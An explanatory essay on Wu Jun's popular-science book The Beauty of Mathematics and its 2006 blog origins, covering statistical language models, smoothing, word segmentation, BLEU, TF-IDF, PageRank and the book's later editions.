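# Wu Jun's The Beauty of Mathematics (《数学之美》) and the statistical view of AI

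## Grammar rules against statistics before 2006

*The Beauty of Mathematics* (《数学之美》) is a Chinese popular-science book in which the computer scientist Wu Jun explains the mathematics behind web search, speech recognition and machine translation. It grew out of a series of articles he began publishing on Google's China blog in April 2006. Wu had worked in these fields himself. He took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Tsinghua University. Fan's library notice *数学之美* records that he won a best-paper prize at a national conference on speech interfaces in 1995. In *我的三堂人生课* ("My Three Life Lessons"), a 2023 speech to new doctoral graduates of Johns Hopkins University, Wu said he had arrived at the university in Baltimore in 1996 with two suitcases and a few hundred dollars. He wrote his doctorate there on language models for speech recognition under Sanjeev Khudanpur, and one of his papers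 won the top prize at the European speech conference Eurospeech. He joined Google while it was still small. His first job there was to remove spam from the search results, according to the seventeenth article in his series, *数学之美 系列十七* (Wu, 2006). He then wanted to return to language research, but his manager, Amit Singhal, persuaded him to write the search algorithms for Chinese, Japanese and Korean instead.

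A corpus is a large body of machine-readable text, such as newspapers, parliamentary debates or office letters, from which a program takes counts. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. If "good" appears 1,000 times in a corpus and "morning" comes straight after it 50 times, the conditional probability of "morning" given "good", written P(morning | good), is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. A statistical language model combines these probabilities to give every sequence of words a probability, so "good morning everyone" gets a higher one than "morning everyone good". In the simplest useful version, the bigram model, each word's probability depends only on the word before it, and the program needs no definition of grammatical categories such as nouns.

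### Rules and odds

Most people who wanted computers to handle language began with grammar rules. In *数学之美 系列一*, the first article of the series, Wu (2006) writes that the natural idea was to have the machine learn grammar and then take sentences apart, as a pupil does. In such a rule-based system, experts write a dictionary and a set of rules (for example, a sentence is a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and a noun phrase may be an article and a noun), and the program fits each sentence to them. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky gave this approach a mathematical form. He defined a formal grammar as a finite set of rules that generates all the sentences of a language and nothing else. Wu calls Chomsky the greatest linguist in history, and in the same passage he says that several decades of rule-based language processing produced almost no breakthrough.

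The rival proposal, to treat language as a matter of probability, came from Claude Shannon, who in 1948 founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. *Frederick Jelinek 1932-2010* (Juang and Rabiner, 2011) describes a guessing game named after Shannon, in which a person and a computer compete to supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. Information theorists expected the computer to win by picking the word that most often follows the preceding ones, without using the sentence's meaning.

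Wu says this idea lay idle until the 1970s because the computers of Shannon's day could not process enough text. That is surely part of the reason, but in the history Liberman (2010) gives in *Fred Jelinek*, opinion mattered at least as much. Shannon warned in 1956 that information theory had become a bandwagon. Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* followed a year later and convinced many people that word statistics could not capture syntax, while researchers in artificial intelligence were modelling everything from vision to conversation as theorem proving. A committee chaired by John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government in 1966 to stop paying for machine translation. In a 1969 letter, Pierce compared people who built speech recognisers to "mad inventors". He thought a typewriter that took dictation would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge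 of English.

Liberman also recalls an objection to statistics that hardware cannot explain. In the late 1970s, when the fast computers of Wu's account had already arrived, he suggested that Ken Church, then a doctoral student at MIT, collect some transcriptions and attach probabilities to his grammar rules. Church replied with a saying of one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Church later became one of the leading advocates of counting.

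### Speech as a noisy message

Fred Jelinek, a Czech-born information theorist, did the most to bring Shannon's idea back. He taught at Cornell and later at Johns Hopkins, where Wu came to know him. Wu (2006), in *数学之美 系列八*, writes that Jelinek spent ten years at Cornell immersed in information theory until he grasped the true nature of language processing. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, gave a less grand account. As a student he had sat in on Chomsky's lectures with his wife and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser refused. He chose Cornell because a linguist there, Charles Hockett, offered to work with him on applying information theory to language. By the time Jelinek took up the post, Hockett had lost interest and was composing operas. Ten years later, Jelinek forgot to arrange any work for the summer of 1972, telephoned a colleague at IBM, and learned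 that a speech group was starting there. Within weeks IBM offered him the job of running it.

Jelinek's group treated speech recognition as a problem of communication, while other researchers treated it as a problem of artificial intelligence or pattern matching. In the group's account, a speaker has a string of words W in mind, which the mouth, the room and the microphone turn into a sound A. The recogniser has to find the W that most probably produced A. Engineers already had a theory for recovering a message from a distorted signal, and Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses on it.

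What the recogniser wants is the W with the highest P(W | A), the probability of the words given the sound. Nobody can tabulate that directly for every possible sound. Bayes' rule turns it round: P(W | A) equals P(W) × P(A | W) divided by P(A). Since P(A) is the same for every candidate, it cannot affect which one wins, and it drops out. This leaves the noisy-channel formula:

**choose the W that maximises P(W) × P(A | W)**

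The first factor, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say W. The second, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone who says W will produce this particular sound. "They have two cars" and "they have too cars" sound alike, so only the language model can distinguish them. "Two cars" and "two cards" are both ordinary English, so the choice between them depends on the sound. Separating the two models also makes training more practical, because the acoustic model needs transcribed recordings, which are expensive, while the language model can be trained on plain text.

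At first the group avoided having to estimate P(W) by recognising sentences from a small artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol", whose probabilities the designers had set themselves. Around 1978 they moved to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They now had to estimate P(W), and they assumed it should come from English grammar. Stan Petrick, one of the linguists on loan to the group, told them not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. Another colleague, John Cocke, suggested trigrams, so they counted runs of three words and let each word's probability depend on the two words before it.

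Raw counts would not do, though. Speakers constantly produce trigrams that the corpus does not contain, and if the model gives such a trigram probability zero, the recogniser is bound to get the sentence wrong. The remedy is smoothing, which adjusts the estimates so that unseen combinations keep some probability. IBM's first method mixed three frequencies:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

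Each f is a relative frequency from the corpus, and the weights λ are non-negative and add up to one. If the three words never appear together in the corpus, the frequency of the pair still contributes to the estimate, and if the pair never appears either, the frequency of the single word does.

Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* shows how much P(W) matters by giving error rates for a 5,000-word recogniser with successively better language models. With no language model, so that every word was equally likely everywhere, the recogniser got 69.2 per cent of words wrong. Plain word frequencies reduced this to 32.8 per cent, bigrams to 7.4 and trigrams to 5.1. Bigrams look back only one word, which can carry little of English grammar, yet they removed more than three quarters of the errors that plain word frequencies had left.

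In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation, changing only the letters. To translate a French sentence F, the program treats F as if its writer had been thinking in English and looks for the English sentence E that maximises P(E) × P(F | E). The group took its counts from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. The reception was hostile. An anonymous reviewer who rejected the first translation paper in 1988 wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, quotes Chomsky's 1969 verdict that the notion of the probability of a sentence is "an entirely useless one", and adds that most experts in the field agreed.

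### A sentence nobody had said

In 1957, Chomsky argued that what speakers know about grammar cannot be a matter of probability. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but any speaker of English can tell that only the first is grammatical. Presumably nobody had ever uttered either string, or any part of either. So, he reasoned, a statistical model, which is based only on what people have said, must reject both on the same grounds.

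The step that fails is the one from "never seen" to "equally improbable". Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that it holds only if the model's probabilities are raw relative frequencies, and statisticians had a better method before Chomsky wrote: I. J. Good published a smoothing technique, due to Alan Turing and himself, in 1953. Pereira then did the sum. He used a bigram model in which the first word of a pair does not predict the second directly. It predicts one of 16 hidden classes, and the class predicts the next word:

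P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) × P(c | x), summed over the classes c

An algorithm finds the 16 classes that best fit a body of newspaper text, without human labels. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar class probabilities. The model can therefore estimate the probability of "green ideas" even if the pair never appears in the text, because other words like "green" appear before other words like "ideas". For a vocabulary of 5,000 words, a full table of pairs has 25 million entries, while the class model has about 160,000. In Pereira's model, Chomsky's grammatical sentence is about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal.

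This refutes the claim about "any statistical model", since one counterexample is enough. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. Jon Sprouse and colleagues made the comparison with trigrams and found a factor of about 38 instead of 200,000. They agree that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings. Because the factor varies so much between models, it is not a good measure of how grammatical a sentence is.

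Probability and grammaticality also differ in ordinary cases. "The the" is a common typing error and very likely scores higher than many faultless sentences of thirty words. This is harmless in speech recognition, where the program only has to rank a few candidates for the same stretch of sound, but it matters to a linguist who wants a theory of what makes a sentence grammatical. Whether anyone can build such a theory on the probabilities of word strings was still disputed when Sprouse and colleagues wrote. Pereira acknowledged the other gaps. The statistical models that worked in practice had failed to capture the way sentences nest inside one another without limit, and they had barely been applied to the question of how children learn a language. A program that learns to answer one kind of question about a text, such as what its topic is, also does not understand the text the way a reader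 does, because a reader can answer many kinds.

### Jelinek and the linguists

In Wu's portrait, Jelinek came to loathe linguists, first because of the professor who went off to write operas and then because those at IBM talked well but delivered little. Wu has him say, in the best-known joke in the field, that each time he fired a linguist, the error rate of his speech recogniser fell by one percentage point.

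Only Wu's version seems to include the percentage point. Juang and Rabiner quote Jelinek as saying "my payroll goes down and the performance of my speech recognizer goes up". Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* page lists two more versions. In Jelinek's own recollection, reported by the textbook writers Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, the linguist leaves rather than being fired: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". They date the remark to a workshop in December 1988, but the published proceedings do not contain it. The speech researcher Roger Moore dates it to 1985 and gives "phonetician/linguist" instead of "linguist". Jelinek certainly said something of the kind, perhaps more than once, but nobody has the exact words.

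That fits what Jelinek wrote about the group. IBM's management lent it three linguists, Petrick among them, and after some years they went back to their own department. Jelinek mentions no dismissals. He and his colleagues were dissatisfied with trigrams and "sure" that a grammatical model would do better, so in 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to mark up a large collection of English sentences with their grammatical structure. They wanted quantity above all, and they wanted the marking done by intelligent native speakers, not linguists. They welcomed grammar that a program could count, but rejected grammar that an expert writes down from his own knowledge.

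Wu's own doctoral work also combined grammar with statistics. In *Combining nonlocal, syntactic and n-gram dependencies in language modeling*, Wu and Khudanpur (1999) added the topic and syntactic structure of a sentence to a trigram model of telephone conversations. Each addition improved recognition, and the combined gain was nearly the sum of the two. Syntax helped most where a phrase or clause separated a word from the earlier words that best predicted it, since a trigram model uses only the previous two words. Wu left out the role of syntax when he introduced statistical language models to readers of Google's blog in 2006.

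## What the 2006 blog series taught about language, translation and search

Google's China blog published the first article of *The Beauty of Mathematics* on 3 April 2006, with a note that pieces on mathematics in search and language processing would appear regularly. Fourteen more followed by 23 August. The pace then slowed, and Wu published the nineteenth, on Bayesian networks, on 28 January 2007. The series probably continued into the summer, since Alibaba Cloud's *Bloom Filter Python* reposts a July 2007 article from the same blog on a compact way to check whether an item belongs to a set, a subject typical of Wu. By the end of August 2007, Wu was three chapters into another series, 浪潮之巅, on the history of technology companies.

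### From word counts to sentences

The first article starts from a practical problem: a program that recognises speech or translates has to judge whether a string of words makes a sentence people would understand. Wu uses a statistical language model for this. The probability of a sentence S made of the words w₁ to wₙ is a product:

P(S) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

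This follows from the definition of conditional probability and assumes nothing about language. The trouble lies in the later factors. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the tenth word of a sentence has about 2 × 10³³ possible histories, and no corpus could contain more than a sliver of them. So Wu turns to the bigram model, whose restriction to the previous word he calls the Markov assumption:

P(S) ≈ P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₂) × … × P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)

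Each factor is then a ratio of two counts, like the 50/1,000 for "good morning":

P(w | previous word) = count(previous word, w) / count(previous word)

Suppose "good" makes up one word in a thousand, "morning" follows it 5 per cent of the time, and "everyone" follows "morning" 2 per cent of the time. Then "good morning everyone" has a probability of 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a million. This number matters only in comparison with the probabilities of other strings.

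Unseen pairs are as much of a problem here as unseen trigrams were at IBM. If "plumber" never follows "good" in its 1,000 occurrences, the model gives "she is a good plumber" a probability of zero. Wu does not discuss this problem in the first article, saying only that a good model involves many details and that Jelinek and his colleagues worked them out beautifully.

A cruder kind of smoothing than IBM's mixture of frequencies pretends that every possible pair occurred slightly more often than it did:

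P(w | previous word) = (count(previous word, w) + δ) / (count(previous word) + δV)

Here V is the number of words in the vocabulary, and the term δV keeps the probabilities adding up to one. With V = 5,000 and δ = 1, the probability of "good plumber" rises from zero to 1 in 6,000, but that of "good morning" falls from 5 per cent to 0.85 per cent, because the formula adds 5,000 imaginary sightings to the 1,000 real ones. Setting δ = 0.01 gives more sensible probabilities of 4.8 per cent for "good morning" and about 1 in 100,000 for "good plumber". Engineers choose δ by testing values on text left out of the counts.

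Wu (2006), in *数学之美 系列七*, measures how much a language model helps using perplexity, which Jelinek introduced. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the program still has to choose from at each point. Wu's figures come from the speech recogniser Sphinx, built by Kai-Fu Lee, who by 2006 was running Google's engineering institute in China. With no language model, the perplexity was 997. A model that recorded which words could follow which, without their probabilities, reduced it to 60, and adding the probabilities cut it by a further two-thirds, to 20. In the first article, Wu credits the whole drop from 997 to 20 to the statistical model, but most of it came from the list of permitted pairs, which is not so far from a grammar rule.

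### Where one Chinese word ends

Chinese text has no spaces, so a program has to find the words before it can count pairs of them. Wu's second article, published on 10 April, is about this task, called word segmentation. The simplest method, which he credits to Liang Nanyuan of Beihang University, scans the sentence from left to right and at each point takes the longest string found in a dictionary.

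The dictionary scan fails on 发展中国家, "developing countries". The correct division is 发展/中/国家 (develop / in the midst of / country), but after 发展 the scan takes 中国, "China", instead of the shorter 中, which gives 发展/中国/家 (develop / China / home). In the 1980s Wang Xiaolong of the Harbin Institute of Technology developed the dictionary method into a theory that a sentence should divide into as few words as possible. Both divisions here have three words, so the theory doesn't distinguish between them.

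The statistical method works out the probability of each division and keeps the higher. Both begin with 发展, so the probability of that word cancels out and two factors remain on each side. The counts in this table are invented:

| Division | Second word | Third word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 发展/中/国家 | 中 follows 发展 in 2,000 of 10,000 cases: 0.2 | 国家 follows 中 in 5,000 of 50,000 cases: 0.1 | 0.02 |
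| 发展/中国/家 | 中国 follows 发展 in 100 of 10,000 cases: 0.01 | 家 follows 中国 in 100 of 100,000 cases: 0.001 | 0.00001 |

The correct division wins by 2,000 to 1, and nobody had to tell the program what a developing country is.

A longer sentence has too many divisions to try one by one. Wu's sample sentence, about Chinese space officials going to a meeting in the United States, has 20 characters. Each of the 19 gaps between them may or may not be a word boundary, so there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible divisions. Wu recommends the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the sentence from left to right. For each word that could end at a given point, it keeps only the most probable division of the text up to that point that ends in that word. It can safely drop the others because, in a bigram model, the probability of the next word depends only on the word before it.

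Wu writes that researchers before 1990 tried to resolve ambiguous divisions with grammar rules, without much success. He says Guo Jin of Tsinghua University then solved the problem with a statistical language model, cutting the error rate to a tenth of what it had been. Wu gives neither the error rates nor the test material, so the claim is hard to judge. What counts as an error is also partly a convention. Linguists disagree about whether 北京大学, Peking University, is one word or two, and Wu himself would keep it whole for translation and split it for speech recognition.

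The method also involves a circularity, because counting how often 国家 follows 中 requires a corpus already divided into words. Either people divide it by hand, or a program has to find the words and the counts together. Wu's reading list includes a paper by Sun Maosong on segmentation without a dictionary or hand-crafted training data, so researchers were already working on the second option.

### The translation test of 2005

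In the first article, Wu offers one piece of hard evidence that statistical methods work better than rules. He writes that the US standards agency evaluated all machine translation systems in 2005, and that Google's was the best in the world and far ahead of every rule-based system.

"All" is too strong. NIST (2005), the results page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists 20 participants, most of them research laboratories, and warns against reading the exercise as a test of products. The entrants translated 100 news-agency articles from Arabic, 100 from Chinese, or both, into English. In the main track they could train only on data from one distributor, the Linguistic Data Consortium. The top two scores, and that of SYSTRAN, a long-established company whose system was rule-based, were as follows:

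| Entrant | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.5131 | 0.3531 |
| Information Sciences Institute, University of Southern California | 0.4657 | 0.3073 |
| SYSTRAN | 0.1079 | 0.1471 |

These are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 1. BLEU measures how many of the words in a machine's translation, and how many of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in human translations. If the human version is "the minister left on Monday", the machine translation "the minister left on Friday" matches four of the five words, three of the four pairs and two of the three triples, although it has the day wrong. The correct translation "On Monday the minister departed" also matches four words, but only two pairs and no triples. NIST used four human translations of each article, which makes it more likely that one of them contains the machine's wording. It still cautioned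 that no single measure captured every aspect of quality.

The weakness matters for Wu's argument because it affects some systems more than others. A statistical system chooses its output partly by how common each run of words is, and its developers can tune it to raise its BLEU score. A rule-based system may produce a correct sentence in words that the human translators didn't choose. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compared BLEU scores with human judgements and found that BLEU could badly underrate SYSTRAN's rule-based translations.

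They also pointed to an entry in the 2005 test from a company called Linear B. In its statistical system, people who knew no Arabic improved the English by choosing among phrases the program offered. Human judges put it first, although its score of 0.4300 was lower than those of five fully automatic systems. NIST (2006) added three more automatic measures and human assessment the following year, though the public results still gave only BLEU. For a separate translation contest in 2009, Koehn, Callison-Burch and Schroeder told participants that the official measure was human ranking of the sentences.

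BLEU is a reasonable way to compare Google with the runner-up, since both systems were statistical. It is least reliable for comparing either of them with SYSTRAN, which is the comparison Wu's argument depends on. A gap as wide as 0.51 to 0.11 is unlikely to be all bias, but nobody can tell from the scores how much of it is bias.

Google attributed much of its success to scale. Och (2005), in *The machines do the translating*, wrote that the system had learned from documents and their translations, without handwritten rules, and that Google's computers made it easy to run many experiments on huge data sets. The test allows a partial check of this explanation, because it had a second track in which entrants could train on any publicly available data. With that option, Google's Arabic score rose from 0.5131 to 0.5137 and its Chinese score fell from 0.3531 to 0.3516. The runner-up in the main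 track could also use the same data as Google, so extra data did not produce Google's lead on this test. The remaining explanations are computing power, better methods or more careful tuning, and the scores are not enough to distinguish between them.

The test articles were also all news. In *Google (谷歌)工具栏的“小特点”与“大目标” 之二*, Pan (2006) introduced the translation button on Google's browser toolbar to Chinese users and said its results were sometimes amazingly accurate, sometimes baffling, and generally quite good for standard news.

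Word pairs alone cannot settle every choice in translation. "Bush" may be a president or a shrub, and Wu says no grammar has ever dealt well with such ambiguities. He reports that some programs had translated the name of the presidential candidate John Kerry as a small Irish cow. A practical solution is to use mutual information, which measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. From a large corpus, the program collects the words most strongly associated with the president, such as "Congress" and "Washington", and those most strongly associated with the shrub, such as "soil" and "plant". It then checks which group appears more often near the "Bush" it has to translate. Ken Church, the former student who had once scorned counting, was one of the method's inventors.

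### Ranking web pages

The articles on search also treat a text as a collection of words to count. A search engine's index lists the pages that contain the words of a query, but there may be a million such pages, and the engine has to rank them. Wu (2006), in *数学之美 系列九*, explains the standard method, TF-IDF, with the query 原子能的应用, "applications of atomic energy". The query has three words: 原子能 (atomic energy), 的 (a particle, roughly "of") and 应用 (application).

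The first part, term frequency (TF), is the number of times a word occurs on a page divided by the length of the page. Without the division, long pages would have an unfair advantage. In Wu's example a page of 1,000 words contains 原子能 twice, 的 35 times and 应用 five times. The three frequencies add up to 0.042, but more than 80 per cent of that comes from 的, which is useless for identifying the topic.

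The second part, inverse document frequency (IDF), corrects this. It is log(D/D_w), where D is the number of pages on the web and D_w the number that contain the word. Wu assumes a billion Chinese pages and uses natural logarithms:

| Word | TF | Pages with the word | IDF | TF × IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 原子能 | 0.002 | 2 million | log 500 = 6.2 | 0.0124 |
| 的 | 0.035 | 1 billion | log 1 = 0 | 0 |
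| 应用 | 0.005 | 500 million | log 2 = 0.7 | 0.0035 |

The page scores 0.0159, though Wu prints 0.0161 because of a small arithmetic error. One occurrence of 原子能 now counts for about as much as nine of 应用. Karen Spärck Jones of Cambridge proposed IDF in 1972, but Wu complains that she didn't explain why it should be a logarithm rather than, say, a square root. One reason comes from Shannon's information theory, where the information in an event is the logarithm of one over its probability, and D_w/D is the probability that a page picked at random contains the word.

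TF-IDF measures what a page is about, and PageRank measures how important it is. A page has a high PageRank if many pages link to it, and links from pages with a high PageRank count for more. The definition is circular, so the computer starts by giving all pages the same value and recalculates until the values settle. Wu says the final order of search results depends roughly on relevance multiplied by PageRank.

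Google News used TF-IDF as well. Wu (2006), in *数学之美 系列 12*, remarks that a computer cannot really read the news and can only calculate quickly. He describes an article by a list of 64,000 numbers, one TF-IDF value for each word in the vocabulary, and treats the list as an arrow in a space of 64,000 dimensions. If two arrows point in nearly the same direction, the articles are probably on the same subject. Wu measures how close the directions are by the cosine of the angle between the arrows, using a formula Chinese pupils learn at school.

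Website owners soon learned to exploit both scores. In November 2006, Wu described camera shops that listed brand names repeatedly on their pages, in tiny type or in the background colour so that visitors would not see them. Adding 100 hidden copies of 原子能 to Wu's 1,000-word page would raise its TF-IDF score about 36-fold, from 0.0159 to about 0.58, without making the page more useful. After PageRank arrived, people set up hundreds or thousands of empty websites to sell links.

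Wu compares catching spammers to removing engine noise from a phone call made in a car. The engine's frequency is steady, so a few seconds of sound are enough to identify and cancel it. Spammers' methods cannot be random either, or they would not raise a page's rank, and spammers do not invent a new one every day. Google could therefore collect examples for a while and then remove the offenders automatically. The comparison omits that spammers, unlike an engine, can adapt to the filter. Wu says elsewhere in the article that many of the sites Google caught changed their method. Word statistics gathered from ordinary writing are a good guide to a page's subject only while its author has no reason to manipulate them, and a search engine gives every author a reason. Wu accepted that there was no permanent cure and called the work a long game of cat and mouse.

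### Simple models and learned rules

Wu's taste for simple methods came partly from that work. He had designed an elegant program for identifying spam, which would have taken three to six months to build and train. His colleague Amit Singhal wanted something quick. Within a month or two the team had halved the amount of spam, and the vice-president for engineering rewarded each member with a family holiday in Hawaii. Wu compares Singhal's algorithms to the AK-47 rifle because they are easy to use and never jam.

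By August 2006 Wu had turned his preference for simple models into a principle. He illustrated it with the history of astronomy in a lecture to Google's engineers in China, which he summarised in the fourteenth article. Ptolemy put the earth at the centre and needed 40 circles. Copernicus put the sun there and needed eight to ten for a planet, but his predictions were worse at first. Kepler, who had inherited the best observations of the time, then found that a single ellipse was enough. Wu concluded that a correct model is simple in form, that it may at first be less accurate than a polished wrong one, and that research needs a great deal of accurate data. He called TF-IDF and PageRank the "ellipse models" of web search.

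The lesson fits the bigram model badly. Planets move very nearly in ellipses, but nobody thinks a word depends only on the word before it. Wu says in the nineteenth article that such Markov chains are a very rough simplification of many real problems. The bigram model succeeded because it was useful and easy to train, even though it was not correct.

Some of Wu's own examples were not simple, and several used grammar. The language model from his doctorate used both topics and syntax. He told readers in November that training it took three months on 20 workstations, even after he had found a way to make most such training about a hundred times faster. To recognise Chinese addresses, Wu recommended a diagram of permitted steps, such as from province to city to street, which is a small grammar. It rejects any address with a spelling mistake, so engineers attach probabilities to the steps and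 have the program find the most likely reading.

The fifteenth article, on 23 August, contrasts two researchers who had studied under Mitch Marcus at the University of Pennsylvania. One of them, Michael Collins, pursued perfection. Wu says that Collins's parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, was for a long time the best in the world because Collins had studied every detail. Wu once got the source code from him, hoping to adapt it, and found it so detailed that he could hardly improve it.

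Eric Brill looked for the simplest method that could work. Wu illustrates Brill's approach with a program that turns pinyin, the Roman spelling of Chinese sounds, into characters. The program starts by choosing the most common character for each syllable, so it may write 常识 (*changshi*, "common sense") as 长识. It then uses the context to generate possible corrections, such as replacing 长 with 常 where 长 stands for *chang* and the next character is 识. It tests them all on a corpus in which people have marked the right answers and keeps only those that help. It repeats this until it finds no more useful corrections. Wu, who regards Brill as his first teacher in America, used this method with him to label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and says that nobody beat their results for many years.

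Brill's method produces a list of if-then rules that a linguist could read, and might well have written. Unlike in a traditional rule-based system, the corpus determines which rules stay on the list. People still have to mark the right answers and decide what form a rule can take, so even here the machine does not learn from raw text alone.

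## The book from 2012: editions, prizes, readers and critics

### From blog posts to chapters

Posts and Telecom Press in Beijing turned the series into a book. According to the blurb of Wu's third edition, he rewrote nearly all the posts for print so that readers without training could follow the mathematics. A Sichuan University library notice about the second edition dates the rewriting to 2014, but that is probably the date of the second edition.

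The first edition almost certainly dates from 2012. Most sources give that year, though Routledge, which sells the English version, *The Beauty of Mathematics in Computer Science*, gives 2011. The book's main prize, the eighth Wenjin Book Award, also fits 2012 better, because the National Library of China presented it in April 2013 to books from the year before.

The book keeps the main text of each chapter light and moves much of the harder mathematics into optional passages headed "extended reading". These explain, for example, how to train a maximum entropy model and how often a Bloom filter gives a false alarm. One of them deals with unseen word pairs, which Wu had left out of his first article, using the smoothing technique of Good and Turing. If N_r is the number of different pairs that occur exactly r times in the corpus, a pair seen r times counts as

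r* = (r + 1) × N_(r+1) / N_r

sightings. Suppose a corpus of a million word pairs contains 100,000 different pairs that occur once and 30,000 that occur twice. A pair seen once then counts as 2 × 30,000/100,000, or 0.6 sightings. The probability this frees goes to the unseen pairs, which together receive N₁ divided by the size of the corpus, here 10 per cent. Engineers usually leave the common pairs alone, since their counts are already reliable, so "good morning" does not lose most of its probability as it did when the program added one to every count.

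Another passage takes up Wu's complaint that Karen Spärck Jones never explained the logarithm in TF-IDF. Sun (2020), in *The Beauty of Mathematics in Computer Science Notes*, sets out the derivation. Assume that all D pages have the same length, M words, and that a word w appears c times on each of the D_w pages that contain it. The probability of w in the whole collection is then (c × D_w)/(M × D), and the information in one occurrence, in Shannon's sense, is

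−log P(w) = log(D/D_w) + log(M/c)

The first term on the right is the IDF. Wu concludes that a word's TF-IDF rises with the information it carries and the number of times it appears on a page, as one would expect from information theory.

His own example shows how much the second term matters. With a billion pages of 1,000 words each, and the word frequencies from the query about atomic energy, the figures are:

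| Word | Information per occurrence | IDF | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 原子能 (atomic energy) | 12.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 的 (particle) | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 应用 (application) | 6.0 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

If a search engine multiplied term frequency by the full information, 的 would contribute 0.117 to the page's score and 原子能 only 0.025, so the useless particle would again determine the ranking. TF-IDF works because it drops the second term of the information formula. The derivation shows where a logarithm could come from, but it doesn't justify dropping that term.

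### More data or a better model

The second edition (2014) added material on big data and machine learning. CRC Press published the English hardback, *The Beauty of Mathematics in Computer Science* (Wu, Wu and Wang, 2018), on 5 November 2018. It lists Rachel Wu and Yuxi Candice Wang alongside Jun Wu. The English edition includes the second edition's new chapters but omits the chapter on Mitch Marcus and his students, which contrasts Collins and Brill. The third Chinese edition (2020) added chapters on the mathematics of blockchains, on quantum communication and on the mathematical limits of AI.

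In the big-data chapter, Wu discusses the importance of data, then statistics, then why the data must be big. Rare events are a large part of the reason, and language has many of them. If people use a certain three-word sequence once in every ten million words, a corpus of a million words has a 90 per cent chance of not containing it. A corpus of a billion words will contain it about 100 times, which is enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly 10 per cent. With the smaller corpus, even the best smoothing gives only a guess based on shorter sequences.

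A large corpus can make up for a crude model. In 2007 Thorsten Brants, Franz Och and colleagues at Google showed this with a method they named Stupid Backoff. The program scores a run of words by its relative frequency in the corpus. If the run does not occur there, the program drops the earliest word and multiplies the score of the shorter run by 0.4. The scores do not add up to one, so they are not probabilities. Stupid Backoff did worse than the best smoothing method of the time on smaller corpora, but the difference shrank as the corpus grew, and the method needed so little computation that the team could train it on two trillion words.

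In 2009 Google's Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, whose bigram model had answered Chomsky, argued in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data," much as Wu does, that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They put more weight than Wu on where the data come from. They argued that translation and speech recognition succeeded early because people already produce translations and transcripts for their own purposes, while hardly anybody marks up sentences with their grammar.

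Collecting more data does not correct a biased sample, however. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. George Gallup correctly predicted Roosevelt's win from about 50,000 interviews, because his sample was more like the electorate. Adding the wrong kind of text can also be of little use, which may be why Google gained nothing from unrestricted data in the 2005 translation test.

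### Google Brain

The other new chapter is about Google Brain, a project that began in 2011 to build very large neural networks. Wu describes it as an artificial neural network that runs in parallel on a large scale. In theory, he writes, its only advantage over an ordinary network is its size, but size can make a seemingly simple tool very powerful.

A neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and puts the total through a curve f:

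y = f(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

In speech recognition, the first layer might receive the strength of the sound at different frequencies, and each node in the last layer might stand for a vowel. A common curve is f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Without the curve, the layers would only multiply and add, and a stack of them could do no more than a single layer.

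Training begins with arbitrary weights and a set of examples for which people have supplied the right answers. The program measures the error on the examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Take a node with a single input of 1, a weight of 0 and no constant term, and suppose the right answer is 1. The node produces 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −0.25, so a step of size 1 raises the weight to 0.25. The node now produces 0.56, and the squared error falls to 0.19. In a network with several layers, the program works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find the slope for each earlier weight. The program repeats these steps until the error stops falling.

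A layer of 1,000 nodes that feeds another 1,000 has a million weights, and a program needs many examples to set them well. A large network therefore needs a lot of data and many machines. In 2012 Google Brain's researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with about a billion connections on images from YouTube. One of its nodes came to respond to cats' faces, although nobody had labelled the pictures.

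Wu then compares neural networks with Bayesian networks, the subject of his nineteenth article. A Bayesian network is also a diagram of nodes and arrows, but its nodes stand for things that may or may not be true, such as rain and wet grass. Each node has a table of probabilities that depends on the nodes pointing to it. Wu stresses their similarities. In both kinds of network, a node depends directly only on the nodes that feed it, a restriction much like that of the bigram model. Both learn their numbers from data and need a lot of computation, and Wu considers them about equally accurate on many classification problems. He thinks Google chose neural networks because their structure is standard. Every node does the same kind of calculation, whereas a Bayesian network can combine its variables in any way, which makes it more flexible but also more complicated.

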